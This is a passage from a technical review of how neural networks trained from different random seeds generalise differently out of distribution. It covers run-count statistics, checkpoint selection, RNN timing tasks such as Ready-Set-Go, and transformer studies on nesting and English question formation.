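Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar contrast in speech recognition. They adapted a released speech model six times, starting from the same weights but using a different seed each time. The six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the collection used for training, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection, Common Voice. Choosing a network by its validation score would have picked the worst one on Common Voice,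 because the seed with the best in-distribution result extrapolated worst.

The same experiment shows why a larger test set can't replace additional networks. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998, the uncertainty about one network's result shrank ninefold, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22. Estimating how much networks differ from one another more precisely requires training more of them.

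### How many networks to train

Suppose that a fraction p of training runs ends in a certain solution. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of training runs produce a particular solution, the chance that none of five runs produces it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A researcher needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The formula also gives an upper bound when a solution never turns up. If none of n runs shows it, the highest frequency still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p that makes (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05:

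p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five runs this is 45%, and for 100 runs it is 3%. From about 30 runs upwards, 3/n is a good approximation.

| Number of runs | Chance of missing a solution found in 10% of runs | Upper bound on a solution's frequency if no run shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 12% | 14% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3% |

Two networks can show that a task has more than one solution if they happen to differ, but showing that other solutions are rare takes far more networks. Even if ten networks all follow the same rule, a second rule could still appear in a quarter of runs. Some solutions are rarer than that. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni in which only a small number of 5,000 RNNs learned to combine familiar operations in new ways. A 95% chance of seeing a solution that appears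 in 1% of runs requires 299 runs.

Estimating how often networks follow a rule also takes many runs. If 3 of 10 networks follow it, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency is 7% to 65%, which narrows to 21% to 40% if 30 of 100 do. These intervals apply only to the training recipe used, because all its runs may share a bias.

When the outcome is a graded score, the number of networks needed depends on how much the score varies between runs. Ginjala and colleagues compared groups of speakers by dividing the highest group error rate by the lowest. They estimate that a researcher needs 3 networks per setting for gender, 5 for ethnicity and 94 for accent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 in this ratio between two settings. They consider these numbers accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the estimate of the variation comes from six runs.

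For large models, even five full training runs may cost too much. Researchers can instead repeat only the last stage of training, as in the BERT experiment, or reset part of a trained model and continue training. Zhao and colleagues reset a released language model 80 times, each time giving its final attention layer and output layer new random weights before training it further. Because the resulting versions all keep most of what the original model learned, they probably differ less than models from separate full training runs would.

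Researchers should report each network's result, however many networks they train, because an average can hide which solutions the networks learned. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on the question task, in which a network may move the first auxiliary verb or the main one. The three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy on the diagnostic sentences, so most of them applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer networks had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their average would have been the same as that of the three-layer networks.

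### Matching the networks before testing them

Networks that have learned the task to different degrees may respond differently to unfamiliar inputs for that reason alone. Training every network until its loss falls to a common threshold prevents this better than training them all for the same number of steps. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten seeds of the Pythia language model at each of five sizes. The same skill appeared at very different points in training, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared.

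Some spread remains after this, and the researcher should report it. Huang and colleagues, who trained the 3,400 RNNs mentioned earlier, stopped each run three epochs (passes through a fixed amount of training data) after it reached a threshold. Across their settings, the standard deviation of the final loss was between 1% and 18% of its mean. Even the largest spread was small in absolute terms, because the losses averaged less than 2% of their values before training. The spread also didn't rise and fall with the differences the researchers were studying, which is evidence that it didn't cause them. A more direct check is to plot each network's OOD result against its final training loss.

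Networks that match closely on one score can still differ in other respects. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten classifiers of handwritten digits and stopped training each one when its accuracy reached 99.4%. They used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change to an image below a given size can alter the network's answer. At one such size, it succeeded on 54% of images on average, with a standard deviation between networks of 29 points, compared with 0.06 points for accuracy. Le and Cao argue against training several networks and presenting only the most robust one, because this turns the seed into a setting to tune.

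Some runs never reach the threshold. Excluding them is reasonable if the researcher sets the criterion before seeing any OOD results. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight language models that differed only in initial weights and data order. Five ended with a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The paper excludes these three on quality alone, and this decision was made before computing the measure of interest. It still lists their results. Listing them matters because one solution may be harder to learn than another. If most of the failed runs were heading toward the harder solution, excluding them would make it look rarer than it is.

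The researcher should also decide in advance which checkpoint, or saved copy of the network from during training, to test. A network's OOD behaviour can change while its training loss gives no sign of it, as Li and Sreedhar (2026) found in *Natural Ungrokking*, so choosing among checkpoints after seeing the OOD results amounts to choosing the rule. Two simple policies avoid this:

- Test the last checkpoint. Conklin did this on COGS, where nearly every model scored above 99% in-distribution and the validation score was no help in choosing.
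- Test the checkpoint with the best in-distribution validation score. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) uses this rule and never selects by test score. In one of its studies, two seeds serve to choose the learning rate and three others provide the reported results, so the setting can't be tailored to the networks in the report.

### Separating the architecture from the seed

If one LSTM, a type of RNN, follows one rule and one transformer follows another, the difference could come from the architecture or from the seeds. Telling which requires several networks of each kind. Suppose 4 of 5 LSTMs follow a rule and only 1 of 5 transformers does. If the architecture made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 21% of the time. For a split of 16 of 20 LSTMs and 4 of 20 transformers, chance would do so less than 0.1% of the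 time.

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports an early comparison between one network whose design makes it treat rotated inputs consistently and one ordinary network. Only the ordinary network got worse at unfamiliar angles. Training five independent pairs showed that the architecture caused this difference. It also exposed a weakness in one of the measures, the error at unfamiliar angles divided by the error at familiar ones. For one seed, this ratio reached 5.45, mainly because the error at familiar angles was only 2 degrees.

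In a crossed design, researchers train every architecture or setting with every seed, so they can measure how much of the variation comes from each. Ginjala and colleagues combined three levels of audio compression with three seeds. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in error-rate differences between ethnic groups, and compression for 8%. For differences between age groups, compression accounted for 91% and the seed for 5%. The main source of variation can therefore depend on which behaviour the researcher measures, even within one set of networks.

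Using the same seed for two architectures doesn't match their initial weights because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the weights that one seed produces in networks of different sizes have no meaningful relation. Both architectures can still receive the training data in the same order if the order has its own seed. Li and colleagues used such a "shuffle seed" for their parentheses networks, so every network with the same shuffle seed received the million training strings in the same order. Separate seeds also let a researcher hold the initial weights fixed and vary only the data order, or the reverse.

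### Fifty networks in each of 68 settings

The experiment by Huang and colleagues, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, applies most of these precautions at once. They trained 50 RNNs in each of 68 settings, using four tasks:

- In the flip-flop task, the network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on several channels and must keep reporting the last pulse on each one.
- In delayed discrimination, it receives two pulses with strengths between 2 and 10, separated by 5 to 20 time steps, and must report which was stronger.
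- In sine wave generation, a constant input specifies a frequency and the network must produce the wave.
- In path integration, it receives a direction and speed at each step and must keep track of its position.

They measured each network's loss L on the OOD trials, which had a doubled delay in delayed discrimination and a doubled total length in the other tasks, and took the standard deviation across the N networks in a setting:

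σ = √[ (1/N) Σ (Lᵢ − L̄)² ]

They also compared the networks' dynamics and weights. For the dynamics, they recorded each network's activity on its training trials and fitted a linear rule that predicts how the activity changes from one moment to the next. The distance between two networks is the difference that remains between their rules after the best possible rotation or reflection. As a check, they measured the distance between separate samples of activity from the same network, and these distances were about a tenth as large as those between different networks. For the weights, they measured the distance between two networks' recurrent weight matrices after renumbering the neurons to match as well as possible.

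The researchers made the tasks more complex, mainly by adding channels. They also varied the networks' width, which is the number of neurons, and feature learning, which is how far training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it starts with. Finally, they tried two kinds of regularisation, one that penalises the weights to push them towards a few dominant patterns and another that pushes many of them to zero.

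| Change | Dynamics on training trials | Weights | OOD loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Wider network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| More regularisation | More alike | More alike | More alike |

A researcher can use these factors to make networks more uniform or more varied. Someone looking for uncommon solutions, for example, might start with small, unregularised networks. Widening an ordinary RNN can also weaken its feature learning, so Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rates to hold feature learning steady. Without this adjustment, training became unstable in the wider flip-flop networks, and their dynamics became less alike.

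The feature-learning row shows the mismatch between activity and behaviour mentioned earlier. Comparing only internal activity on familiar trials would have made the networks with the most varied OOD losses look the most uniform.

There are at least two reasons for caution about this result. First, in three of the four tasks, stronger feature learning also raised the average OOD loss, and larger losses tend to vary more. If every network's loss doubled, the standard deviation would double too, even if each network still followed the same rule as before. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would help separate greater variability from higher average loss. Second, the measure of dynamics used only training trials, so it would not detect networks that move through the same states for the first 20 steps of a delay and then diverge. Repeating the comparison on the longer trials would show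 whether networks behave differently despite having similar dynamics, or whether their dynamics also differ once the trained range ends. Huang and colleagues leave open how dynamics and behaviour are linked.

### Testing the measure of spread

The standard deviation of the loss can't distinguish networks that make opposite errors of the same size. In delayed discrimination, for example, the correct answer is +1 when the second pulse is stronger and −1 when the first is, and each occurs on half of the trials. Suppose that after a delay of 40 steps, network A always answers +1, network B always answers −1 and network C always answers 0.

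A's final answer is right on half of the trials and off by 2 on the other half, so its mean squared error on that answer alone is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. B's error is also 2. In a population of 25 copies of A and 25 of B, the losses therefore have a standard deviation of zero, although A and B give opposite answers on every trial.

C is off by 1 on every trial, so its loss is 1. A population of 25 copies of A and 25 of C has a standard deviation of 0.5, even though A's answers are closer to C's than to B's. The standard deviation is therefore larger for the population whose networks behave more alike.

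Comparing the networks' answers directly avoids this problem. For each pair of networks, the researcher averages the squared difference between their outputs on the same trials, which gives 4 for A and B and 1 for A and C. If the answers are categories, the researcher can instead use the share of trials on which the two networks disagree. In the population of As and Bs, 625 of the 1,225 pairs disagree on every trial and the rest never do, so the average disagreement is 51%.

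Networks also disagree on familiar inputs, so their rate of disagreement on in-distribution data is the baseline. The copies of BERT had 93.1% agreement on MNLI, so their baseline was 6.9%.

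## Stretching delays, amplitudes and intervals in recurrent networks

Many laboratory tasks for recurrent networks have a few adjustable numbers, such as the length of a delay or the strength of a pulse. This makes an extrapolation test easy to set up, because the researcher can raise each number beyond its training range and record the output. Turner and colleagues, who also ran the two-neuron experiment, did this with three larger tasks from neuroscience:

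- In delayed discrimination, the two-pulse comparison described earlier, the strengths again range from 2 to 10, and the delay lasts up to 24 steps. Fifteen steps after the second pulse, the network must answer with an output pulse, whose sign depends on which input was stronger.
- In interval discrimination, the network receives two identical pulses. The first comes 10 to 30 steps into the trial, and the second comes 10 to 30 steps after the first. The sign of the output pulse must show which of these two intervals was longer.
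- In interval reproduction, also called Ready-Set-Go, a Ready pulse and a Set pulse arrive 20 to 50 steps apart. The network must produce a Go pulse when the same interval has passed again after Set.

They trained 400 plain RNNs of 20 to 50 neurons on each task and stopped training each network when its mean squared error on the training trials reached 0.0001.

### Reading an extrapolation plot

In an extrapolation plot for interval reproduction, each row is one trial and the horizontal axis is the time since Ready. The interval between Ready and Set grows from row to row, so the Set pulses form a diagonal line. If the network reproduces the interval t, its Go pulse comes at time 2t, so the Go pulses form a second diagonal line. Every trained network's plot has these two lines for intervals from 20 to 50, but the plots differ outside that range.

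An RNN has no clock, so it has to measure time by how far its state has moved. *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (2019) describes this in a 256-neuron RNN. The first pulse starts the state along the same path on every trial, and the state's position on that path when the second pulse arrives represents the interval between the pulses.

There are several ways to build a Ready-Set-Go network on this principle. Consider three idealised ones:

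- The copying network measures an interval of any length and reproduces it.
- The shared-path network uses one path for both waiting periods and produces Go at the end of it. From Ready, the path takes 60 steps. If Set arrives at step 50, when the state is 10 steps from the end, Set moves it back to a point 50 steps from the end.
- The looping network's state goes round a closed loop every 60 steps after Ready. Set moves it from the loop to a separate path that leads to Go, and the point at which it leaves the loop determines how long that takes.

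| Interval between Ready and Set | First Go, copying network | First Go, shared-path network | First Go, looping network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 160 | 60 (before Set) | 100 |
| 110 | 220 | 60 (before Set) | 160 |

All three are correct within the trained range. At an interval of 80, the shared-path network reaches the end of its path before Set arrives and produces Go anyway. This early Go comes 60 steps after Ready however late Set is, so the early pulses form a vertical line in the plot. Turner and colleagues found such a line in a real network whose activity followed the same path in both waiting periods.

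The looping network responds to an interval of 80 as it does to one of 20, because its state is at the same point on the loop after both. Its responses therefore repeat as the interval grows, which is the sign of a limit cycle. In one of the real networks, the state followed an almost circular path between Ready and Set on trained trials, and the extrapolation plot showed that this path led into a limit cycle.

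The loop must take more than 30 steps, because otherwise two of the trained intervals would leave the state at the same point and the network could not respond correctly to both. A test that stops at an interval of 55 may therefore end before the responses repeat. A slowly fading oscillation can also look like a limit cycle for a period or two, so testing intervals several periods long helps tell them apart.

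In some plots, a Set pulse that arrived after Go produced a second Go. Set always came before Go in training, so the training data don't determine how a network should respond to a late Set, and activity on trained trials did not reveal this response. The second Go is a real difference between networks, but they may still measure the interval in the same way.

Delayed discrimination has three adjustable numbers, the two pulse strengths and the delay, so its plot is a cube. The correct answer doesn't depend on the delay, so a flat boundary should divide the cube however long the delay is. The network has to remember the first pulse. One network did this by settling close to a different fixed point for each pulse strength, while another circulated on a different limit cycle for each. The network with limit cycles answered correctly on trained trials wherever in the cycle the second pulse arrived,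 but its output oscillated with stronger pulses and longer delays.

The networks trained on interval discrimination also had strikingly different plots, but these were harder to connect with the paths that the networks' states followed.

### From trajectories to a graph

An extrapolation plot shows only outputs, and comparing 400 plots by eye is slow and subjective. Turner and colleagues therefore wrote a program that compresses each network's dynamics into a small graph of nodes and arrows, which they call its reduced dynamics. The program works as follows:

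1. It starts the network in a chosen state and lets it run without input. Each state along the way becomes a node, stored with its output, and an arrow leads from it to the next state.
2. It applies a task input, such as Set, at suitable states on this path and records the state that follows immediately.
3. From each of these new states, it runs the network without input until the activity repeats or almost stops. The result is a new branch, which an arrow labelled with the input joins to the original path.
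4. It checks whether the new branch converges with an existing one. If so, it merges them from the earliest point at which they meet.
5. It simplifies the graph with a list of local rules, each of which applies to a group of up to four nodes. A node in the finished graph stands for all the states that have the same output and the same input-dependent past and future.

Merging requires a measure of how close two states are. For states h₁ and h₂, the program uses

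score = 2‖h₁ − h₂‖ / (q(h₁) + q(h₂))

where q is the distance that a state moves in the next time step. The score is the gap between the states divided by their average step length. If two states are 0.1 apart and each moves 0.2 per step, the score is 0.5 and they are probably converging. If each moves only 0.01 per step, the same gap gives a score of 10. The program merges two branches when a run of successive pairs scores below a threshold. A lower threshold preserves more detail, so the number of solution types that a researcher finds depends partly on this setting.

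In a finished graph, an arrow that leads from a node back to itself without any input represents a limit cycle. If a Set arrow leads back to the same node, the network uses the same path for both waiting periods. If a route leads from Ready to Go without including Set, the network can produce Go too early.

The graph leaves out durations, so it cannot show whether the interval after Set equals the interval before it, as the task requires. The researcher still needs the extrapolation plot for that. The program also gives only one Ready and one Set per trial, because trying every input in every state would create too many branches to manage. Two networks that respond differently to a second Ready pulse could therefore have the same graph.

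### A handful of types

Most of the networks fell into a few types. The table combines their results with those for the LSTM and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), two other architectures that Turner and colleagues trained on interval reproduction. Both have gates that control how much of the previous state the network keeps.

| Task and architecture | Number of main types | Share of networks in them | Predictability from trained activity (κ) |
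|---|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction, plain RNN | 4 | 93% | Above chance |
| Interval reproduction, GRU | 5 | 87% | 0.61 |
| Interval reproduction, LSTM | 5 | 87% | 0.52 |
| Interval discrimination, plain RNN | 4 | 88% | 0.45 |
| Delayed discrimination, plain RNN | 8 | 69% | 0.46 |

In delayed discrimination, 124 of the 400 networks fall outside the eight main types. This may be due to the method as much as the networks, because the task has more kinds of input and the program compressed its graphs less. Each pool also contains networks of four sizes, and how size affects the mix of types is still an open question.

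Some types appeared in all three architectures, but their frequencies differed. The most common type among the GRUs occurred in none of the 400 plain RNNs, so by the formula in the previous section, it makes up at most about 0.75% of plain RNNs at 95% confidence. Changing the architecture was a far quicker way to find this type than training more plain RNNs.

The last column of the table shows how well activity on trained trials predicted a network's type. This matters to neuroscientists, who can record an animal's brain during a task but cannot run it without input for thousands of steps. Turner and colleagues measured features such as the curvature of the path between Ready and Set, the speed at its end and the angle between the paths in the two waiting periods. They trained a classifier on 90% of the networks and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 50 random splits.

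Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects the classifier's accuracy for chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of correct predictions and c is the share expected by chance. If chance would give 30% correct, a κ of 0.46 corresponds to about 62% correct. Activity on familiar trials therefore helps predict how a network will extrapolate, but not well enough to replace testing it directly. In interval reproduction, the classifier often confused the two most common types, which behave similarly during the trained intervals and differ only after Go.

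### A task with differences only of degree

Turner and colleagues also tested context-dependent integration, the task of adding up whichever of two input streams a cue selects. All the networks had an approximate line attractor, a row of fixed points along which the state can rest at any position. The state's position along the row stores the running total.

The researchers gave these networks five unusual input patterns that each summed to zero, so the correct final output was always zero. The errors varied considerably, even among networks with very low training error, but were all of the same general kind. Longer training reduced this variation, but not to the level seen on training trials.

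They also took five measurements of each network's internal dynamics, including how well they could reconstruct an earlier input from the network's current state and how closely the input weights lined up with the line attractor. None of these measurements correlated significantly with the errors on the unusual inputs. The networks differed in many largely independent ways, and no single internal measurement could replace the extrapolation test.

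This test was milder than the other three in one respect, because its inputs lasted 30 steps, as in training, while the others extended durations beyond those used in training. An imperfect line attractor lets the stored total drift slowly, and this drift would be more noticeable in a longer trial.

### Is there a universal solution?

This fourth task was chosen because earlier work had found a universal solution to it. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: context-dependent integration, a three-channel flip-flop task and sine wave generation. The networks covered 96 combinations of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation, with 30 seeds for each combination.

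On the flip-flop task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered values. Between them were saddle points, which attract the network's state from some directions and repel it in others, guiding it from one memory to another. To compare networks, the researchers started each one 100 times near every fixed point and recorded where its state went. The resulting maps of fixed points and transitions were very similar across architectures.

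The shape of the activity varied much more. On a standard similarity measure, a trained tanh network could be closer to an untrained one than to a trained ReLU network. Using only this measure would have exaggerated the differences between networks that solve the task in the same way.

The universality finding also has limits. The method could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded those with an unusual number, which made up less than 10% of the population but were the most likely to have learned a different solution. For comparison, only 7% of the plain RNNs trained on interval reproduction fell outside the four main types. The maps for context-dependent integration also differed somewhat between activation functions. And a map of fixed points captures little of how a timing network works, because the network computes mostly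 while its state is moving.

Turner and colleagues say their results only appear opposite to the earlier ones. They point out that they used different tasks and tested their networks on unexpected inputs. They also conjecture that a task has fewer solutions if it requires an informative output at every moment. A flip-flop network must constantly output the values it remembers, and each wrong value adds to the loss. A Ready-Set-Go network has to output zero until Go, so its state can take many different paths in the meantime.

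Small changes to a task can also affect the solution that networks learn. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports that networks trained to remember a cue usually formed stable fixed points. When the task continued for 30 milliseconds after the response, most networks formed limit cycles instead and performed similarly.

In *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, Turner and Barak trained 30 networks on pairs of tasks, with a separate output for each task. When the loss ignored the unused task's output, the networks almost always used the same region of activity for both tasks. When that output had to be zero, they used separate regions. Requiring zero output can therefore change the dynamics considerably.

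How a network responds to untrained inputs also depends on the input format. *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs* trained RNNs to produce a short or a long interval in two versions of a task with the same trained outputs. In one version, the strength of a single cue specified the interval, and in the other, each interval had its own cue. At intermediate strengths of the single cue, networks produced intermediate intervals. When both separate cues came on at half strength, networks produced an interval close to either the short or the long one.

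These results show that the design of a task influences which solution networks find, but not whether requiring informative output throughout a trial reduces the number of solutions. One could test this directly by training networks on Ready-Set-Go with an additional output that reports the elapsed time at every step, then counting the types again.

### Pushing networks away from the usual solution

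Even if every seed gives the same solution, others may exist. Qian and Pehlevan searched for them directly in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (ICLR 2026). They used context-dependent integration, the three-channel flip-flop task and MemoryPro, in which a network sees an angle, remembers it and reports it when a cue disappears.

For each task, they first trained 40 standard networks, with ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. All 40 learned the solution known from earlier work. For MemoryPro, this is a ring of fixed points in which each position represents an angle.

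They then trained a new network with an additional penalty:

L′ = L + λS

L is the ordinary task loss, and S measures how well a linear formula can predict a standard network's activity from the new network's activity. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Before calculating S, the researchers removed the part of the activity that drives the output, since two networks that produce the same output must share that part. They called the resulting network alt-1. They then trained another network, alt-2, with a penalty for resembling either the standard network or alt-1.

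S measures how well the new network predicts the standard one. If it measured the reverse, the new network could lower the score by keeping a copy of the standard solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity, without changing the computation. Adding irrelevant activity does not lower S, because the copy would still predict the standard network perfectly.

The alternative networks stored information in oscillating activity instead of fixed points. On the flip-flop task, alt-1 had no stable fixed point for any of the eight memories. In MemoryPro, alt-1 represented the angle with a direction that rotated during the memory period.

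To test whether these networks also behaved differently, Qian and Pehlevan varied the input noise in all three tasks and stretched the trials in the first two. In MemoryPro they also varied the memory load, which is the memory period's share of the combined viewing and memory time.

| Task | Where an alternative did better | Where an alternative did worse or no better |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | alt-2 was moderately better with heavy noise, and coped with longer trials | Standard networks were usually better in trained conditions |
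| Flip-flop | alt-2 was moderately better with heavy noise | Most networks performed almost identically elsewhere |
| MemoryPro | alt-1 was clearly better when noise and memory load were both high | alt-1 was clearly worse at low memory loads, and alt-2 never beat the standard networks |

The MemoryPro result is the most informative, because alt-1 did better than the standard networks at high loads but worse in another region. A network that had simply learned the task less well should not beat the standard networks anywhere, and alt-2 never did. But alt-1's advantage at high loads may not have required extrapolation. The training timings allowed loads from 11% to 89%, so part of the sweep covered conditions that were rare in training but not new.

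Each comparison had only one alt-1 and one alt-2 network against 40 standard ones, so the experiment cannot show how reliably the penalty produces these strengths and weaknesses. The alternative networks also tended to do slightly worse in trained conditions, and their flip-flop outputs had visible imperfections, so they were not matched to the standard networks as closely as an extrapolation test ideally requires.

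Still, forty identical results imply only that any other solution occurs in at most about 7% of ordinary runs, and the penalty produced alternatives on all three tasks. To find other solutions to a task, it makes more sense to change the architecture or the loss than to train more seeds.

MemoryPro also fits poorly with the conjecture about informative output. The network has to report the angle only at the end of the trial, yet all 40 standard networks found the same solution. However, the training also differed in other ways, with noise at every step and at least a million iterations. Noise may eliminate solutions that would otherwise work. Qian and Pehlevan leave timing tasks, where ordinary training already produces varied solutions, to future work.

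### Longer delays in recent experiments

In the experiment with 3,400 RNNs, Huang and colleagues compared internal dynamics only on trained trials. More recently, Diaz, Beyer and Hesse (2026) also followed internal dynamics beyond the trained delays in *Modelling chronic stress as excitation-inhibition perturbation in recurrent working-memory networks*. They used a version of delayed discrimination with delays of 400 to 900 milliseconds. They trained 50 networks normally and another 50 while randomly strengthening the connections from inhibitory to excitatory neurons to model chronic stress.

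With the extra inhibition switched off, the normally trained and stress-trained networks both averaged 95.9% correct at trained delays. At delays of 1,200 to 1,800 milliseconds, the normally trained networks averaged 78.8% and the stress-trained ones 67.3%. The difference persisted when the researchers changed the size of the networks and the amount of stress in training.

The reported standard errors imply that accuracy also varied between networks in the same group, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points at trained delays. At the long delays, it was about 16 points in the normal group and 18 in the other. Both are larger than the difference between the group averages, so comparing one network from each group could easily have given the opposite result.

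Diaz and colleagues then measured how far each network's state at the end of a longer delay had moved from its state after 900 milliseconds. At 1,200 milliseconds, the average distance was 0.69 in the normal group and 1.33 in the stress-trained group. At 1,800 milliseconds, the averages were 1.33 and 2.18. At a trained delay of 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ significantly. The internal difference thus became clear in the same range of delays as the behavioural one, although this does not prove that the drift caused the errors. A useful check would be whether the networks that drifted furthest within each group also made the most mistakes.

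An advantage on stretched trials is harder to interpret if the networks already perform differently on the trained ones. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* compares two kinds of RNN trained to reproduce four intervals, with ten networks of each kind. The kind with a second, modulating network had a lower loss on the trained intervals as well as on longer and shorter ones. It may have learned a different solution, or a similar one more accurately.

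Longer sequences can also separate recurrent networks from transformers. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) trained LSTMs and transformers on tasks such as reversing a sequence, with up to 40 symbols per sequence, then tested them on 32 random inputs at every length from 41 to 500. For each architecture, 19 training runs fitted the trained lengths. Of these, 12 LSTM runs and no transformer runs also succeeded on the longer sequences. The runs cover several tasks, so the seven LSTM failures may reflect the task as well as the random seed.

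## Setting two rules in conflict in transformers and image classifiers

Stretching a delay or a sequence shows how far beyond the training range a network's method still works. When two complete rules for a task are known, diagnostic inputs, on which the rules disagree, provide a more direct test. In the parentheses task described earlier, the two rules are EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED.

### 270 transformers on one task

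Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on strings that fit both rules. The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer (the parts that combine information from different positions in the input). They were trained with one of three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking weights unless the task requires them. For each of the 18 combinations, Li and colleagues trained 15 networks, using five seeds for the initial weights and three data orders. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from the training distribution.

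The out-of-distribution test consisted of 1,000 strings with equal counts but the wrong nesting. Li and colleagues scored the answers against NESTED, so a model that followed EQUAL-COUNT on every string would score 0%.

| Layers (90 networks each) | 0% (perfect EQUAL-COUNT) | About 55% (FIRST-SYMBOL) | At least 90% (close to NESTED) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

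Depth and weight decay mattered most. No one-layer network learned NESTED. Two-layer networks tended towards it more than three-layer networks did, so adding layers did not always make the networks more sensitive to nesting. Only three of the 270 networks rejected every test string.

The rule that weight decay favoured depended on the network's depth, although researchers often expect such a penalty to favour the simplest rule. Weight decay moved one-layer and three-layer networks towards EQUAL-COUNT and two-layer networks towards NESTED. At the strongest setting, all the two-layer networks ended on the NESTED side.

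The number of attention heads made no significant difference, but changing only the seed for the initial weights, or only the seed for the data order, often changed OOD accuracy by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, all of which scored above 60% on the test strings, so none of them had learned EQUAL-COUNT. The LSTMs had about 250,000 weights and the transformers between 53,000 and 153,000, so size may account for some of the difference in their results.

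### The networks that judge by the first symbol

The 18 networks in the FIRST-SYMBOL column gave nearly identical answers. All of them were among the 30 networks with one layer and no weight decay. As explained earlier, the FIRST-SYMBOL rule alone can't account for their accuracy on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues suggest that a vestigial circuit is responsible. On this hypothesis, the network learns early in training to check the first symbol because this lowers the loss. It later learns a better method and suppresses the old one on familiar strings, but the old circuit remains and determines the answer on OOD strings.

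Two observations fit this. First, weight decay should gradually remove a circuit that no longer lowers the loss, and no network trained with weight decay ended in this cluster. Second, many one-layer networks that finished with EQUAL-COUNT spent part of training at about 55% OOD accuracy. At the saved checkpoints, one-layer networks with accuracies between 54% and 56% almost always classified inputs by the first symbol. Only five checkpoints were saved per run, so for the rest of training the accuracy is the only evidence of which rule a network was using.

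The same answers also fit a slightly different rule, "accept if the counts are equal and the first symbol is '('". This combined rule classifies the whole training set correctly, because every string that should be accepted passes both checks and every string that should be rejected has unequal counts. On the OOD strings the counts are always equal, so only the first symbol matters, and the rule gives the same answers as FIRST-SYMBOL.

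A network with this combined rule would treat familiar and unfamiliar strings alike and would have nothing to suppress. Its first-symbol check would still be redundant in training, so weight decay could remove it, as the hypothesis predicts. Within the trained lengths, the two explanations predict the same answer to every string, because every string belongs either to the training distribution or to the group with equal counts and wrong nesting. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine the network's internals or test it on longer strings, which raises the problem of untrained position codes.

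### Which auxiliary moves to the front

English question formation, the other task described earlier, has been used for this kind of test for longer. The statement "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" contains two auxiliary verbs, "doesn't" and "does".

- **Move the first auxiliary.** Reading from the left, the first one is "doesn't". Moving it gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
- **Move the main-clause auxiliary.** The words "who doesn't sing" only describe the unicorn. Without them the statement is "My unicorn does move", so the auxiliary to move is "does". The result is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

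Only the second question is grammatical English. In the training questions, any extra clause comes after the main auxiliary, so both rules move the same word.

Researchers often score only the first word of the answer. Under this score, a network that produced "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing does move?" would count as following the main-clause rule, although its full output matches neither rule. The choice of score can reverse a result. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an ordinary transformer favoured the first-auxiliary rule when scored on its full output, but the main-clause rule on the paper's other measure.

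Results on this task have also conflicted for other reasons. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) recount in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that early experiments found no preference for the main-clause rule in ordinary RNNs or transformers. In 2023, Murty and colleagues found that transformers do adopt the rule if they are trained long after they have mastered the training task, an effect the team called structural grokking.

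Ahuja and colleagues noticed that the experiments also differed in their training objectives. Researchers in the early experiments had trained transformers to predict only the question, while Murty and colleagues had trained theirs to predict every word, including those of the original statement. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives and found that only predicting every word consistently led to the main-clause rule and its equivalents in other grammatical tasks. Conclusions about what transformers learn may therefore depend on which words the loss covers.

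### How the training data choose the rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, looked for the cause in the training data. Half of the usual training set consists of questions, and in the other half the network only has to repeat a statement. The repeated statements can include sentences like the one about the singing unicorn, because copying a sentence doesn't reveal which auxiliary should move to form a question.

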